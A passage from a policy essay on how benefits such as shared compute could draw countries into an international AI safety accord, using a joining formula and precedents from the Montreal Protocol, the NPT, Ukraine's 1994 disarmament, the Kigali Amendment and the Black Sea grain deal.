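In the joining formula, a government compares p, its chance of getting a benefit worth T as a member, with q, its chance as an outsider. A rival supplier that ignores the accord will serve both members and outsiders, so it raises both p and q, but it raises q more because outsiders are more likely to need it.

Let r be the chance that the rival delivers the same compute, independent of whether the accord's donors do. Suppose also that the country needs the compute only once. A member gets it from at least one source with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r), and an outsider with probability 1 − (1 − q)(1 − r). The difference between these is

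(p − q)(1 − r)

and the government joins if

g − c + (p − q)(1 − r)T ≥ 0

With the earlier figures (g = 2, c = 5, T = 10), the totals are:

| Rival's chance of delivering (r) | Political tie (p = 0.7, q = 0.3) | Firm legal tie (p = 0.9, q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | +3.75 |
| 0.5 | −1 | +1.5 |
| 0.75 | −2 | −0.75 |

A political tie fails once the rival's chance of delivering exceeds one in four, and a firm legal tie fails once it reaches two in three. A rival that served only countries that stayed out of the accord would do more damage, because it would raise q alone. Neither the American programme nor WAICO is reported to have such a restriction.

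The result depends heavily on the country needing the compute only once. If it could make full use of both offers, it would gain the same amount from the rival's offer whether or not it joined the accord, so the rival would not affect its decision to join. A regulator's office that needs one small cluster is close to the single-need case, while a university with a long queue for chips is closer to being able to use both offers in full.

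The value of r also varies a lot between countries. It must be near 1 for Qatar and was probably high for the Southeast Asian data-centre hosts until November. It is low for a tier 0 country, because neither power has offered such countries much free compute. The accord's compute programme would therefore work best on the countries whose membership reduces risk least. For wealthier hosts, the accord's founders would do better to change the export programmes. The United States could, for example, add accord membership to its selection criteria, which would raise p and lower q without new money.

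### Does sharing compute spread the danger?

Even without a rival, a compute programme might defeat the accord's purpose, because the accord uses compute to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate and the programme would distribute compute. Clare and colleagues say this could give more people the means to misuse AI, for example to develop biological agents. They add that if sharing created new competitors at the frontier, developers might cut safety testing to keep up, which would raise the risk for everyone.

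How serious this is depends on the size of the training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak. If the Indian scheme rented H100s at its average price, that would cost about $52 million, which few university grants would come near. A run of 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's limit, would cost only about $520,000, which an ordinary research grant might cover. The rented chips would also have to work together as one cluster, so access to a large machine matters as much as the money. A project using all of JUPITER could reach 10²⁶ operations in about four months, although in practice many users share the machine.

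If the threshold is high, the objection applies to chip exports on the scale of the Qatar deal but not to cloud credits for universities. It becomes much stronger if the threshold falls as algorithms improve. Compute used to run a model is a separate problem, because a terrorist group with a stolen or downloaded model could do harm without training anything.

#### Limits that a provider can set

Donors have three main answers to the objection. One is to share a model without sharing its weights. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, restrict changes to the model and close an account. Clare and colleagues call this "structured access". It makes misuse harder, though not impossible, and the recipient cannot train a more dangerous system on the company's chips.

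Donors could also limit what users do with raw compute. A programme might cap each project at 100,000 chip-hours, about a seventh of what a 10²⁴ run takes. Seven teams could get round the cap by pooling their shares, so the provider would have to know who is behind each account, much as the American rule now requires. Providers could also classify customers' workloads, since training a large model uses chips differently from ordinary computing. *AI Governance Day*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists four jobs for cloud companies: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against those who break the rules. It also notes that models needing little compute often run on ordinary hardware, where no cloud provider can see them. Engineers might one day build controls into exported chips, but that needs a lot more research.

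The third option is to share finished applications instead of training capacity. A tool that reads chest X-rays or identifies crop disease helps people directly and is of little use to a weapons programme. Health and farming ministries would probably welcome such tools, but they would give a government that wants its own AI industry little reason to sign.

#### Dependence on the provider

Each of these limits leaves the provider in charge. A clinic that relies on a hosted model loses its service if the company closes the account, and local staff cannot repair or replace the model. Most leading models also work best in English, so a country that uses other languages depends on a foreign company to support them. Limits on training can stop local developers from building something better.

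Clare and colleagues describe how a frontier state could exploit its control over access. It could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could provide access generously for some years, wait until public services relied on it, and threaten to cut it off. They add that even sincere safety rules can entrench the states that write them, and cite resentment of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. The American chip rule, though not a case of this kind, shows that a supplier may allow only ninety days, which is not long for a data-centre operator to replace a large customer or find other chips.

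Safety and independence conflict here, and a better contract would not change that. A provider that can switch off a dangerous project can also switch off a harmless one for political reasons. In a reflection on a university event about sharing compute with the Global South, the Duke Deep Tech Program argues that shared compute could protect recipients' agency only under transparent and legitimate governance. This suggests a regional centre with recipients on its board, though it would still need foreign chips.

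A second supplier would give recipients the best protection, but a country that can turn to China when an American company cuts it off also has less need to join the accord to get compute. Founders who want to protect recipients without weakening the incentive to join could instead reduce dependence within the programme. They might promise twelve months' notice before ending a country's access, and let users take their data and any models below the threshold with them. The provider could still suspend a single project immediately if it found signs of prohibited training, provided that the rest of the country's access continued while an independent panel reviewed the case.

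## What happened where benefits were written into the agreement?

A donor can rewrite a contract like this or let it lapse. The negotiators of two older agreements gave developing countries a firmer promise by writing it into the treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and since 1990 it has obliged rich members to pay for the change in poorer ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but most of the multilateral help with this comes from the IAEA, which is older than the treaty and has its own statute.

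### The ozone treaty before it had a fund

The protocol's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The 1987 text required members to halve their use over about a decade. The original Article 5, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay its cuts for ten years. Members also agreed to "facilitate" access to substitutes and the provision of aid, credits and insurance, but the treaty didn't require any government to pay a particular sum or create a body to collect the money.

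China and India stayed out. China joined the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, in September 1989, but it required no cuts. Both governments argued that rich countries had done the damage and should pay to repair it. China and India used few CFCs per person, but they expected to put refrigerators into hundreds of millions of homes, which could have cancelled much of what the members achieved. V, the value to donors of a recipient's membership, was therefore very large for both countries.

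The weak promise was enough for many others. Mexico was the first country to ratify, in March 1988. About 29 developing countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and Malaysia, had joined before the members met in London in June 1990 and agreed to create a fund, according to the dates in UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009).

### The London changes

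*The London Amendment* (UNEP, 1990) added a new Article 10, which set up a financial mechanism that includes a Multilateral Fund. The fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries, such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Developed members pay according to the UN's own budget scale, and the money must come on top of their other aid. An executive committee with balanced membership from developed and developing countries supervises the spending.

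Donors began with $160 million for 1991–93 and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, and each accepted the protocol and the London Amendment on the same day. Some other new members accepted the amendment years after joining the protocol. Turkey joined in September 1991 but accepted the amendment only in 1995, and Costa Rica took seven years. China and India had held out for money, and they evidently wanted the amended protocol because it provided funding.

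Developing countries also wanted some protection if the money failed to arrive. Under Article 5(5), their capacity to meet their obligations, and their implementation of them, "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation" and the transfer of technology. A June 1990 draft published by UNEP still had both "be subject to" and "depend upon" in brackets. "Be subject to" would have looked much more like a legal condition, releasing a country from its cuts if donors did not pay. "Depend upon" can be read as a prediction that poor countries will be unable to comply without help.

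The next paragraphs of Article 5 give the words some practical force. A developing country that has taken "all practicable steps" may notify the secretariat that it can't meet its obligations because it received inadequate finance or technology. The members decide what to do at their next meeting, and until then nobody may open non-compliance proceedings against the country. The country can't release itself from its obligations, but it can have the donors' record discussed. This is weaker than full legal linkage, because a missed payment does not by itself suspend any duty. No country seems to have used the procedure to escape its cuts.

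A change to the voting rules probably gave developing countries more power. In 1987 the members could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, if the majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. This test favoured the big users. The London Amendment replaced it with a requirement for majorities among both developing members and the rest, so either group can now block a tighter limit that goes to a vote. Decisions about the fund follow the same rule.

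The equivalent in an AI accord would be a vote on lowering the compute threshold. Frontier states would probably want votes weighted by compute, or at least a veto. If they accepted the Montreal rule in return for wide membership, countries with no AI developers could together block any reduction until the donors offered more money.

### How much did the fund explain?

The London meeting also strengthened the penalties for staying out of the treaty. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in January 1990, and the amendment required every member to ban CFC exports to them starting in January 1993. Members were also to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop buying those from non-members. A non-member could be exempt from the bans if a meeting of the members found that it was fully complying with the limits.

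| Period | Developing countries joining | What was changing |
|---|---|---|
| To June 1990 | About 29 | Ten-year delay on offer; import ban from January 1990 |
| July to December 1990 | 5 | London text agreed but not in force |
| 1991 | 8, including China | First year of the fund |
| 1992 | About 20, including India | London Amendment in force from August; export ban approaching |
| 1993 | More than 25 | Export ban in force |

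We can't separate the effects of the two inducements from these counts in UNEP's table, because a country that joined got the money and escaped the bans at the same time. But fifteen of the 1992 accessions came in the second half of the year, just before the export ban, including Barbados, Samoa, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Small islands like these imported their CFCs and would have lost their supply if they had stayed out. They could expect little from the fund, which has approved only $350 million for low-volume consumers since 1991, about 9% of the money it divides between low-volume and larger consumers. The trade ban therefore looks like the stronger reason for the small importers to join.

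China and India made their own CFCs and could have managed without imports, so the export ban threatened them much less. The ban on products might have hurt China's appliance industry, but neither country joined until the treaty included a fund. The fund probably explains most of their decision to join, and they mattered more to the ozone layer than all the islands together.

Cheaper substitutes help to explain why countries complied more than why they joined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* reviews several evaluations and concludes that the phase-out went faster and cost less than negotiators had expected. It attributes this largely to unusual channels for transferring technology. The fund paid for some of that transfer, which makes its separate effect harder to estimate. Another IPCC report calls the fund a key factor in getting the technology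 to developing countries.

The sums were modest. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports pledges of $5.14 billion from 1991 to 2025, of which the fund had paid out $3.9 billion. The fund's largest three-year budget, $965 million for 2024–26, is about a third of Guterres's $3 billion target for an AI fund. Members were due to set the ozone fund's next three-year budget in November 2026.

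The fund reports that developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and four other groups of chemicals, and it expects them to phase out HCFCs, the replacements that damage the ozone layer less, by 2030. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that the 147 developing countries were ahead of the required cuts in their use of HCFCs. But they reported making more HCFCs than they consumed in every year from 2014 to 2024, and the surplus had reached almost 20,000 tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone. Some of that may be stock or a flaw in the data, but illegal production has happened before. Scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The fund had paid China to close its CFC factories, so paying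 for closures does not ensure that illegal production won't restart.

The order of events helped too. Funding began in 1991, while the first CFC limit for most developing countries took effect only in 1999, so they had years to convert factories before anyone could find them in breach. The imagined AI accord reverses that order.

### Leverage and a longer list of chemicals

The fund gave developing countries leverage because the members kept adding limits. Each new limit created new costs, and each three-year budget gave recipients another chance to ask for money. In 1995 the members stressed, in UNEP's *Decision VII/4*, that any new controls on developing countries "will require additional funding". The leverage had limits, since the next budget rose only from $510 million to $540 million. The budget grew much more after the 2016 Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), from $540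 million for 2021–23 to $965 million for 2024–26.

HFCs barely affect the ozone layer. Industry adopted them as substitutes for CFCs, and governments later decided to restrict them under the ozone treaty because they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Multilateral Fund approved $138.2 million for projects in 2025, according to its review of that year, and $52.6 million of it, or 38%, went to reducing HFCs.

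The fund was only one cause of this expansion. The treaty had encouraged industry to switch to HFCs, so its members had a good reason to deal with the consequences. Governments also approved the change openly, in an amendment that binds only those that ratify it. A hostile parliament could refuse to ratify, but it can't easily stop a secretariat from gradually taking on new tasks. Still, the fund made the expansion much easier, because developing countries already knew the staff and the procedures and had seen donors pay. The dependence clause in Article 5(5) and the financial duty in Article 10 now cover HFCs as well, so the members did not need to work out a new bargain.

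Writing the benefit into the protocol therefore both gave recipients leverage and helped widen the treaty's work, though only as far as members explicitly agreed.

The formula "agreed incremental costs" kept the Montreal fund from becoming a general development agency. A government could ask the fund to pay for a new cooling line but not for a school. Under a narrow AI accord, the same formula would provide very little, because complying would require only a law, an office and a few trained officials. The countries in the UN debates want compute, skills and AI services, which are not costs of complying with the accord. Drafters could therefore keep the Montreal fund's limit on purpose only by offering a much smaller benefit than these countries want.

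### A right to nuclear technology

The nuclear treaty's benefit clause is older and vaguer. Article IV recognises the "inalienable right" of every party to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and to give due consideration to the needs of developing areas. The article specifies no fund or amount, and it has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's notification procedure.

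The organised help comes mainly through the IAEA, which governments created in 1957, eleven years before the treaty. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) describes how one secretariat runs both the inspections and technical cooperation, which includes training, equipment and expert advice. Projects cover cancer treatment, crop breeding and water management as well as power reactors.

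Voluntary contributions pay for most technical cooperation. The members set a yearly target, roughly €90 million in recent years, and ask each government for a share of it. The agency's statute forbids it to attach political conditions that conflict with the statute's provisions, and countries can receive help without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, which has never joined the treaty and has nuclear weapons, has received projects for decades. In the joining formula, p and q are nearly equal, so technical cooperation by itself gives a government almost no reason to sign the treaty.

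American officials nevertheless present the help as one of the treaty's rewards, though the two are legally separate. Ford (2018), in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech he gave in Vienna as a US assistant secretary of state, described this help as a benefit of the non-proliferation regime for the developing world. His description is fair to the extent that the treaty makes donors more comfortable about sharing, but countries outside the treaty can also draw on the agency's programme.

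### Did nuclear help spread the bomb?

The nuclear record is also relevant to the fear that sharing compute would spread the danger. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) statistically analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk, and he concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. In a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, he gives the example of Iran, which secretly experimented with extracting plutonium between 1988 and 1992, using material it had irradiated in a research reactor supplied by the United States.

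Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own programme, which earlier studies had left out although it is the most widely available source of help. They linked projects on the nuclear fuel cycle (making reactor fuel from uranium and handling it after use) to a higher chance that the recipient would pursue nuclear weapons. This finding is narrower than Fuhrmann's and more useful to a donor because it concerns a particular kind of project.

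A relative increase in the chance of a rare event can be small in absolute terms. Perhaps twenty states have seriously tried to build a nuclear bomb. Spread over some 6,500 country-years between 1950 and 2000 (an average of about 130 countries a year), that is a chance of roughly 0.3% per country per year. If help tripled that chance, it would still be under 1% a year, although it would add up to about 24% over thirty years. Because there are so few cases, the estimates also depend heavily on a few countries, such as India and Pakistan.

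Two objections are stronger than the small numbers. A government that already wanted the option of a bomb had good reason to seek civil agreements, so the ambition may have come before the help. Controlling for security threats only partly addresses this. A signed agreement also may not lead to any deliveries, so counting agreements is a rough measure of help. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the same journal as his article. Kroenig's research ties proliferation to sensitive help, such as technology for making bomb material, rather than to cooperation in general.

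Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation may even have held back weapons programmes in developing countries. Using the case of Tito's Yugoslavia, he argues that cooperation strengthens scientists' position, partly because contacts abroad make it easier for them to leave. A dictator who wants a bomb then has fewer people who could build it. The case is evidence that this can happen, but one country is too few to tell how common it is.

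Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries with and without nuclear power programmes. Those with programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, or to acquire them once they had started trying. Miller accepts that reactors and trained staff make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that the programmes also attract foreign intelligence services, bring in inspectors and create an expensive industry that sanctions could damage. He credits much of this to governments that feared proliferation and built restraints into nuclear trade.

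Miller's result doesn't refute Fuhrmann's, since a power programme and a cooperation agreement are different things, and many countries that received help never built a power reactor. Together, the studies give some reason to worry about help with the fuel cycle and much less reason to worry about ordinary reactors under inspection. In an AI programme, the nearest equivalent of fuel-cycle help is probably large-scale training compute, while a hosted diagnostic tool is closer to help with a cancer clinic. Miller's argument is also a reason to prefer a shared data centre that keeps customer records, because foreign partners can see more of what happens there than in a cluster a government builds alone. Chips are much easier to move than reactors, though, so the comparison is useful only where the hardware stays in place.

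### What Article IV gave recipients

The IAEA's development work was in its statute from the start and did not come from Article IV, but combining it with safeguards has still had a drawback. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, notes that the agency is supposed to promote nuclear power, prevent diversion to weapons and improve safety, without a clear order of priority, and that these conflicting goals sometimes slow the adoption of better inspection tools. An AI office that both received incident reports and distributed compute could face the same conflict when investigating a recipient of its compute.

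The article widened the argument about what the treaty protects. Miller notes that the right can extend to reprocessing and enrichment, the two technologies that can produce material for a bomb, and that some critics call this a "giant loophole". Iran invoked this right to defend its enrichment programme. Governments that wanted to restrict these technologies had to explain why the treaty did not entitle members to them.

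Recipients gained little power over the donors. After India used material from a Canadian-supplied research reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, the main exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and began to coordinate limits on sensitive sales. Developing countries complained that this broke the promise in Article IV, but they had no procedure for suspending their own duties, no vote on the suppliers' rules and no assessed fund to draw on. Frontier states would find it easy to accept a similar right in an AI accord, because it would not oblige them to supply chips. It could cause them difficulty later, when a member with a cluster above the threshold told the inspectors that the cluster was for development.

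## What happened where benefits sat in a separate instrument?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's supporters have also used benefits that are not in its text. Twice in the 1990s, when Article IV was not enough to secure what they needed, they agreed on separate documents without amending the treaty. Negotiators did something similar for refrigerant chemicals in 2016 and for wartime grain shipments in 2022.

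### Ukraine gives up its warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. The United States and Russia wanted it to send them all to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The main source on the bargain is *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011). Steven Pifer worked on the bargain as an American diplomat and was later ambassador to Ukraine, so he is well informed but not neutral. He writes that Ukraine first wanted to settle who would assure the security of its borders, who would pay for the uranium in the warheads and the destruction of the missiles, and on what terms all this would happen.

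Ukraine's parliament first tried to make disarmament legally conditional on benefits. In November 1993 it ratified START I, a treaty cutting American and Soviet long-range nuclear arms, along with a protocol that committed Ukraine to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it said Ukraine would eliminate the weapons only in return for security guarantees and money, and that it was obliged to give up only 42% of the warheads. Washington would not accept this as a ratification. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents put the exchange of weapons for benefits into a political document instead. In February the parliament ratified again without the conditions, by 260 votes to 3.

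Clinton, Kravchuk and Yeltsin's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) committed Ukraine to hand over at least 200 warheads within ten months and Russia to supply reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in the same period. Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle the warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel deliveries and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. Washington had earlier refused to release such aid until Ukraine ratified its commitments. In mid-1993 it agreed to start paying once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles, a step the Americans could see for themselves.

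The presidents put two sensitive promises in private letters. Ukraine's letter set 1 June 1996 as the date for giving up its last warhead. Russia's letter promised compensation for the short-range warheads that Ukraine had returned in 1992, which the two governments later settled by writing off $400–520 million of Ukraine's energy debt. Russia wanted the compensation kept quiet because other former Soviet republics had also returned warheads and might have asked for the same. A benefit clause in the treaty would have been open to every member, whereas a separate and partly secret deal let Russia compensate Ukraine without offering the same to other countries.

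The security promises were deliberately weaker. American officials did not want a treaty that needed Senate approval, so they offered "assurances" rather than "guarantees". Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, and the Americans stated for the negotiating record that it had the weaker English meaning. The assurances would take effect only once Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This was a one-way condition, but it was written into a political text.

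At a ceremony in Budapest on 5 December 1994, Ukraine's president handed over the documents for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the leaders signed the security assurances. In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (United Nations, 1994), Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirm that they will respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force and economic coercion against it. They will seek Security Council help for Ukraine if anyone attacks or threatens it with nuclear weapons. For any other breach, the only remedy is that the signatories "will consult".

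#### What Ukraine received

The exchange of goods went well. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994, and Ukraine had begun to receive fuel by April. Pifer reports minor delays and one serious dispute, over the debt write-off, which threatened to stop the final shipments in May 1996. The last trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline. The United States helped pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers, and the last silo was destroyed in 2001. By the end of the 1990s, Ukraine was among the largest recipients of American aid.

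The assurances failed. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and that December Jacobson and Bradley (2014), in *Expert*, also described the occupation of eastern Ukraine. Russia invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had registered the memorandum with the UN as a treaty in October 2014, but registration could not add remedies that the text lacked.

Timing probably explains the difference more than the kind of benefit does. Ukraine still had warheads to withhold while it waited for the fuel and the debt relief. The assurances had to last after the final warheads had left, when Ukraine could lawfully leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice but could not get the weapons back. In the bargaining model, this is the case where exit is impossible and a donor will give nothing. Putting the assurances in a stronger legal form might not have helped, since the UN Charter already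 forbade the attack.

It is also hard to know how much the package changed Ukraine's decision. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Ukraine could not maintain the warheads, which were nearing the end of their service lives, and its scientists put the cost of building a nuclear reprocessing cycle at $3 billion. Ukraine might have given up the warheads without the package, but later and on worse terms. In January 2014, a few weeks before Russian troops took Crimea, Pifer judged that all three countries had won, in *Getting Rid of Nukes*, a Brookings article for the deal's twentieth anniversary.

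### The price of a permanent treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required its members to decide by majority after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. The nuclear powers wanted a permanent extension. Arab governments had reason to hesitate, because Israel had never joined and most people assumed it had nuclear weapons. A fixed term would have given them another vote, and another chance to bargain, when it ran out.

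The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reports that the Arab states, led by Egypt, made clear that any agreement on extension would depend on commitments to bring in the remaining states and deal with Israel's programme. Fourteen of them drafted a resolution, and the United States, Russia and Britain then sponsored a weaker version that called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

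The NPT Review and Extension Conference adopted its *Resolution on the Middle East* (1995) on 11 May 1995, along with three decisions, which extended the treaty indefinitely, strengthened its reviews and set out principles for disarmament. In the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1996), the extension decision emphasises the other two decisions but does not mention the resolution. The resolution refers to the decisions only in a preamble clause "bearing in mind" that the conference had adopted them. Neither text makes the extension depend on progress towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

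Arab governments nevertheless regard the resolution and the treaty's extension as one bargain. They say they agreed to the extension because of the resolution, which they consider a main pillar of the treaty, according to *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts Resolution on the Middle East*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

That probably overstates what the resolution achieved. Permanent extension needed only a majority, and the extension decision records that "a majority exists" in favour, so the treaty would have become permanent anyway. The package allowed the conference to adopt the extension without a vote. This was valuable because the treaty depends on its members' goodwill, and a public split on the day it became permanent would have harmed it.

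The promised zone does not exist, and Israel is still outside the treaty. The Arab states also gave up the periodic vote when they agreed to a permanent treaty. They were left with the review conference every five years, which adopts its final document by consensus, so any member can block it.

They made good use of this for a while. The NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) confirmed that the resolution "remains valid until the goals and objectives are achieved", and members also agreed to hold a regional conference on the zone in 2012, but it never met. The 2015 review conference collapsed when the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a new deadline for the regional conference. The next review conference failed in 2022 because Russia objected to passages about its war in Ukraine. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the latest review conference,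 suggests that these clashes hid a wider disappointment with weak drafts.

The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, was the third in a row to fail. The 1995 resolution was still on its agenda, and the fourth version of the final document had a section on the Middle East, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. But the 1995 promise does not seem to have caused the failure this time. The draft reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, and consensus apparently broke down because the United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

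Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says the disputed wording was a paragraph on Iran's breach of its obligations, with a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, then proposed that members at least agree to improve the review process. Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. Viet afterwards called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

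These failures do not suspend any state's duties under the treaty. Its text has not changed, inspections continue under the same rules, and no Arab state has left. Frontier states might like this precedent for an AI accord, but a country waiting for compute has good reason not to.

### Private money beside the ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol's own Multilateral Fund already supported the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which also attracted philanthropic money that no government controlled. ClimateWorks' *The Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program (K-CEP)* reports that before the talks, philanthropic donors announced $52 million and donor countries another $27 million to help developing countries move to better cooling. *Kigali Cooling Energy Efficiency Program*, from Sea Change Foundation, one of the funders, puts the private share at $51 million. It describes both sums as a response to developing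 countries, which had asked for support if they were to accept an ambitious timetable.

The private fund, K-CEP, paid for energy efficiency. A factory that redesigns an air conditioner for a new refrigerant can also make it use less electricity. More efficient equipment could double the climate benefit of the amendment, according to the *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an environmental law institute in Washington. But the cost of a more efficient motor is not clearly one of the "agreed incremental costs" that the Multilateral Fund covers. The foundations could pay for it without asking the treaty's members to interpret that term more broadly.

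This tie is the loosest of the four cases. The donors made their offer before governments had agreed a text, so it could reward an ambitious result at the meeting, but it gave no particular country a reason to ratify afterwards. In the joining formula, p and q were probably close to equal.

The donors spent nearly all the money they had promised. K-CEP (2018) reported close to $30 million committed by the end of its first year, with direct support for 38 countries. Over four years it granted $50 million to 54 partner organisations, according to the Cool Coalition (2022). The effects of the grants are less certain. The fund later became the Clean Cooling Collaborative, whose *CCC Finance Program Case Studies Executive Summary* credits $10 million of its grants with having "influenced" more than $600 million of investment. This is the fund's own figure, and some of that investment would surely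 have happened without the grants.

More than 160 parties have ratified the amendment, including China, India and the United States. The foundations' money can account for little of this participation. It was a one-time fund worth about a tenth of the Multilateral Fund's average earlier three-year budget, which IGSD puts at about $500 million. The amendment also gives countries a reason to join by banning trade in HFCs with non-members from 2033. The private pledge may have helped to get earlier dates into the timetable, as its donors intended, but developing countries were bargaining over the treaty's own finance at the same meeting, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

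The amendment's binding limits apply only to chemicals. According to the Ozone Secretariat (2026), developed countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047, depending on their group. The amendment sets no efficiency standard for air conditioners, but the members' later decisions recognise the need to improve efficiency during the phase-down.

### The grain deal and its companion

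Russia's invasion in 2022 closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports and helped push up world food prices. The UN and Türkiye brokered two texts, both signed in Istanbul on 22 July. In the UN's *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye agreed not to attack merchant ships using three Ukrainian ports and set up joint inspections in Türkiye. The agreement ran for 120 days and renewed automatically unless one of the parties gave notice to end or change it.

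The other text was the United Nations' *Memorandum of Understanding between the Russian Federation and the Secretariat*, which ran for three years and was meant to help Russia export food and fertiliser. The memorandum was intended to convince Russia to accept the grain deal, according to Maritime Professional's *Russia Refuses to Renew Black Sea Grain Deal*.

On paper, the two tracks were almost entirely separate. The grain deal does not mention the memorandum. Under its fourth paragraph, the memorandum is not a treaty and creates no rights or obligations under international law. The only link between them is a line in the memorandum in which Russia undertakes to facilitate food exports from the ports that Ukraine controlled.

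Its weakness was that the UN Secretariat did not control what it promised. The United States, the European Union and Britain had imposed the sanctions that hampered Russian trade, and the wary banks and insurers were private companies. None of them signed, and the Secretariat could undertake only to "endeavor" to persuade them.

#### What each side said it got

Ukraine exported more than 32 million tonnes of food under the deal in less than a year, and the World Food Programme shipped over 725,000 tonnes to places such as Afghanistan and Yemen. According to the United Nations' *Determined* (2023), 57% of the total went to developing countries. Russia complained that 26.3 million of the 32.8 million tonnes went to countries with high or above-average incomes. Both claims can be true, because the UN classes large buyers such as China and Türkiye as developing countries and Russia counts them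 among the richer ones.

The two accounts of the memorandum hardly agree. In the United Nations' *The Secretary-General press remarks on the Black Sea Initiative* (2023), Guterres listed American and British licences for food and fertiliser trade, an exemption in EU sanctions, a payment channel for Russia's agricultural bank through JP Morgan, and the release of over 70% of the frozen fertiliser assets that Russia had asked about. He added that Russian grain exports were high and fertiliser exports had nearly recovered.

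In its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Istanbul agreements* (2023), the Russian Foreign Ministry listed five objectives and said the UN had met none of them. One was to reconnect the agricultural bank to SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments. The others concerned imports of spare parts, insurance and access to ports, company accounts abroad, and an ammonia pipeline to Odesa. The ministry added that Russian producers wanted to donate 262,000 tonnes of fertiliser held in European ports, but that two shipments totalling 54,000 tonnes had reached Africa.

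The UN measured progress by how much Russia exported, while Russia measured it by how many obstacles remained. The memorandum did not specify which measure counted, so each side could claim to be right. Donors to an AI fund and its recipients could have the same dispute if donors reported dollars spent while recipients counted working chips.

#### How it ended

In March 2023 Russia agreed to extend the grain deal by only 60 days instead of 120, according to Agri-Pulse's *Ukraine grain export deal renewed*. Exports fell from 4.2 million tonnes in October 2022 to 1.3 million the following May. On 17 July Russia objected to a further extension, saying that the two texts were a package and that Western restrictions were sabotaging it. It offered to return if the West met its demands, including access to SWIFT, according to *Russia's game with the West* (2023) by the Polish research centre OSW.

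Russia left the grain deal lawfully, since the renewal clause did not require it to give a reason. Because the memorandum was a separate instrument, its failings did not count as a breach of the grain deal, but this hardly mattered when the deal came up for renewal every two to four months.

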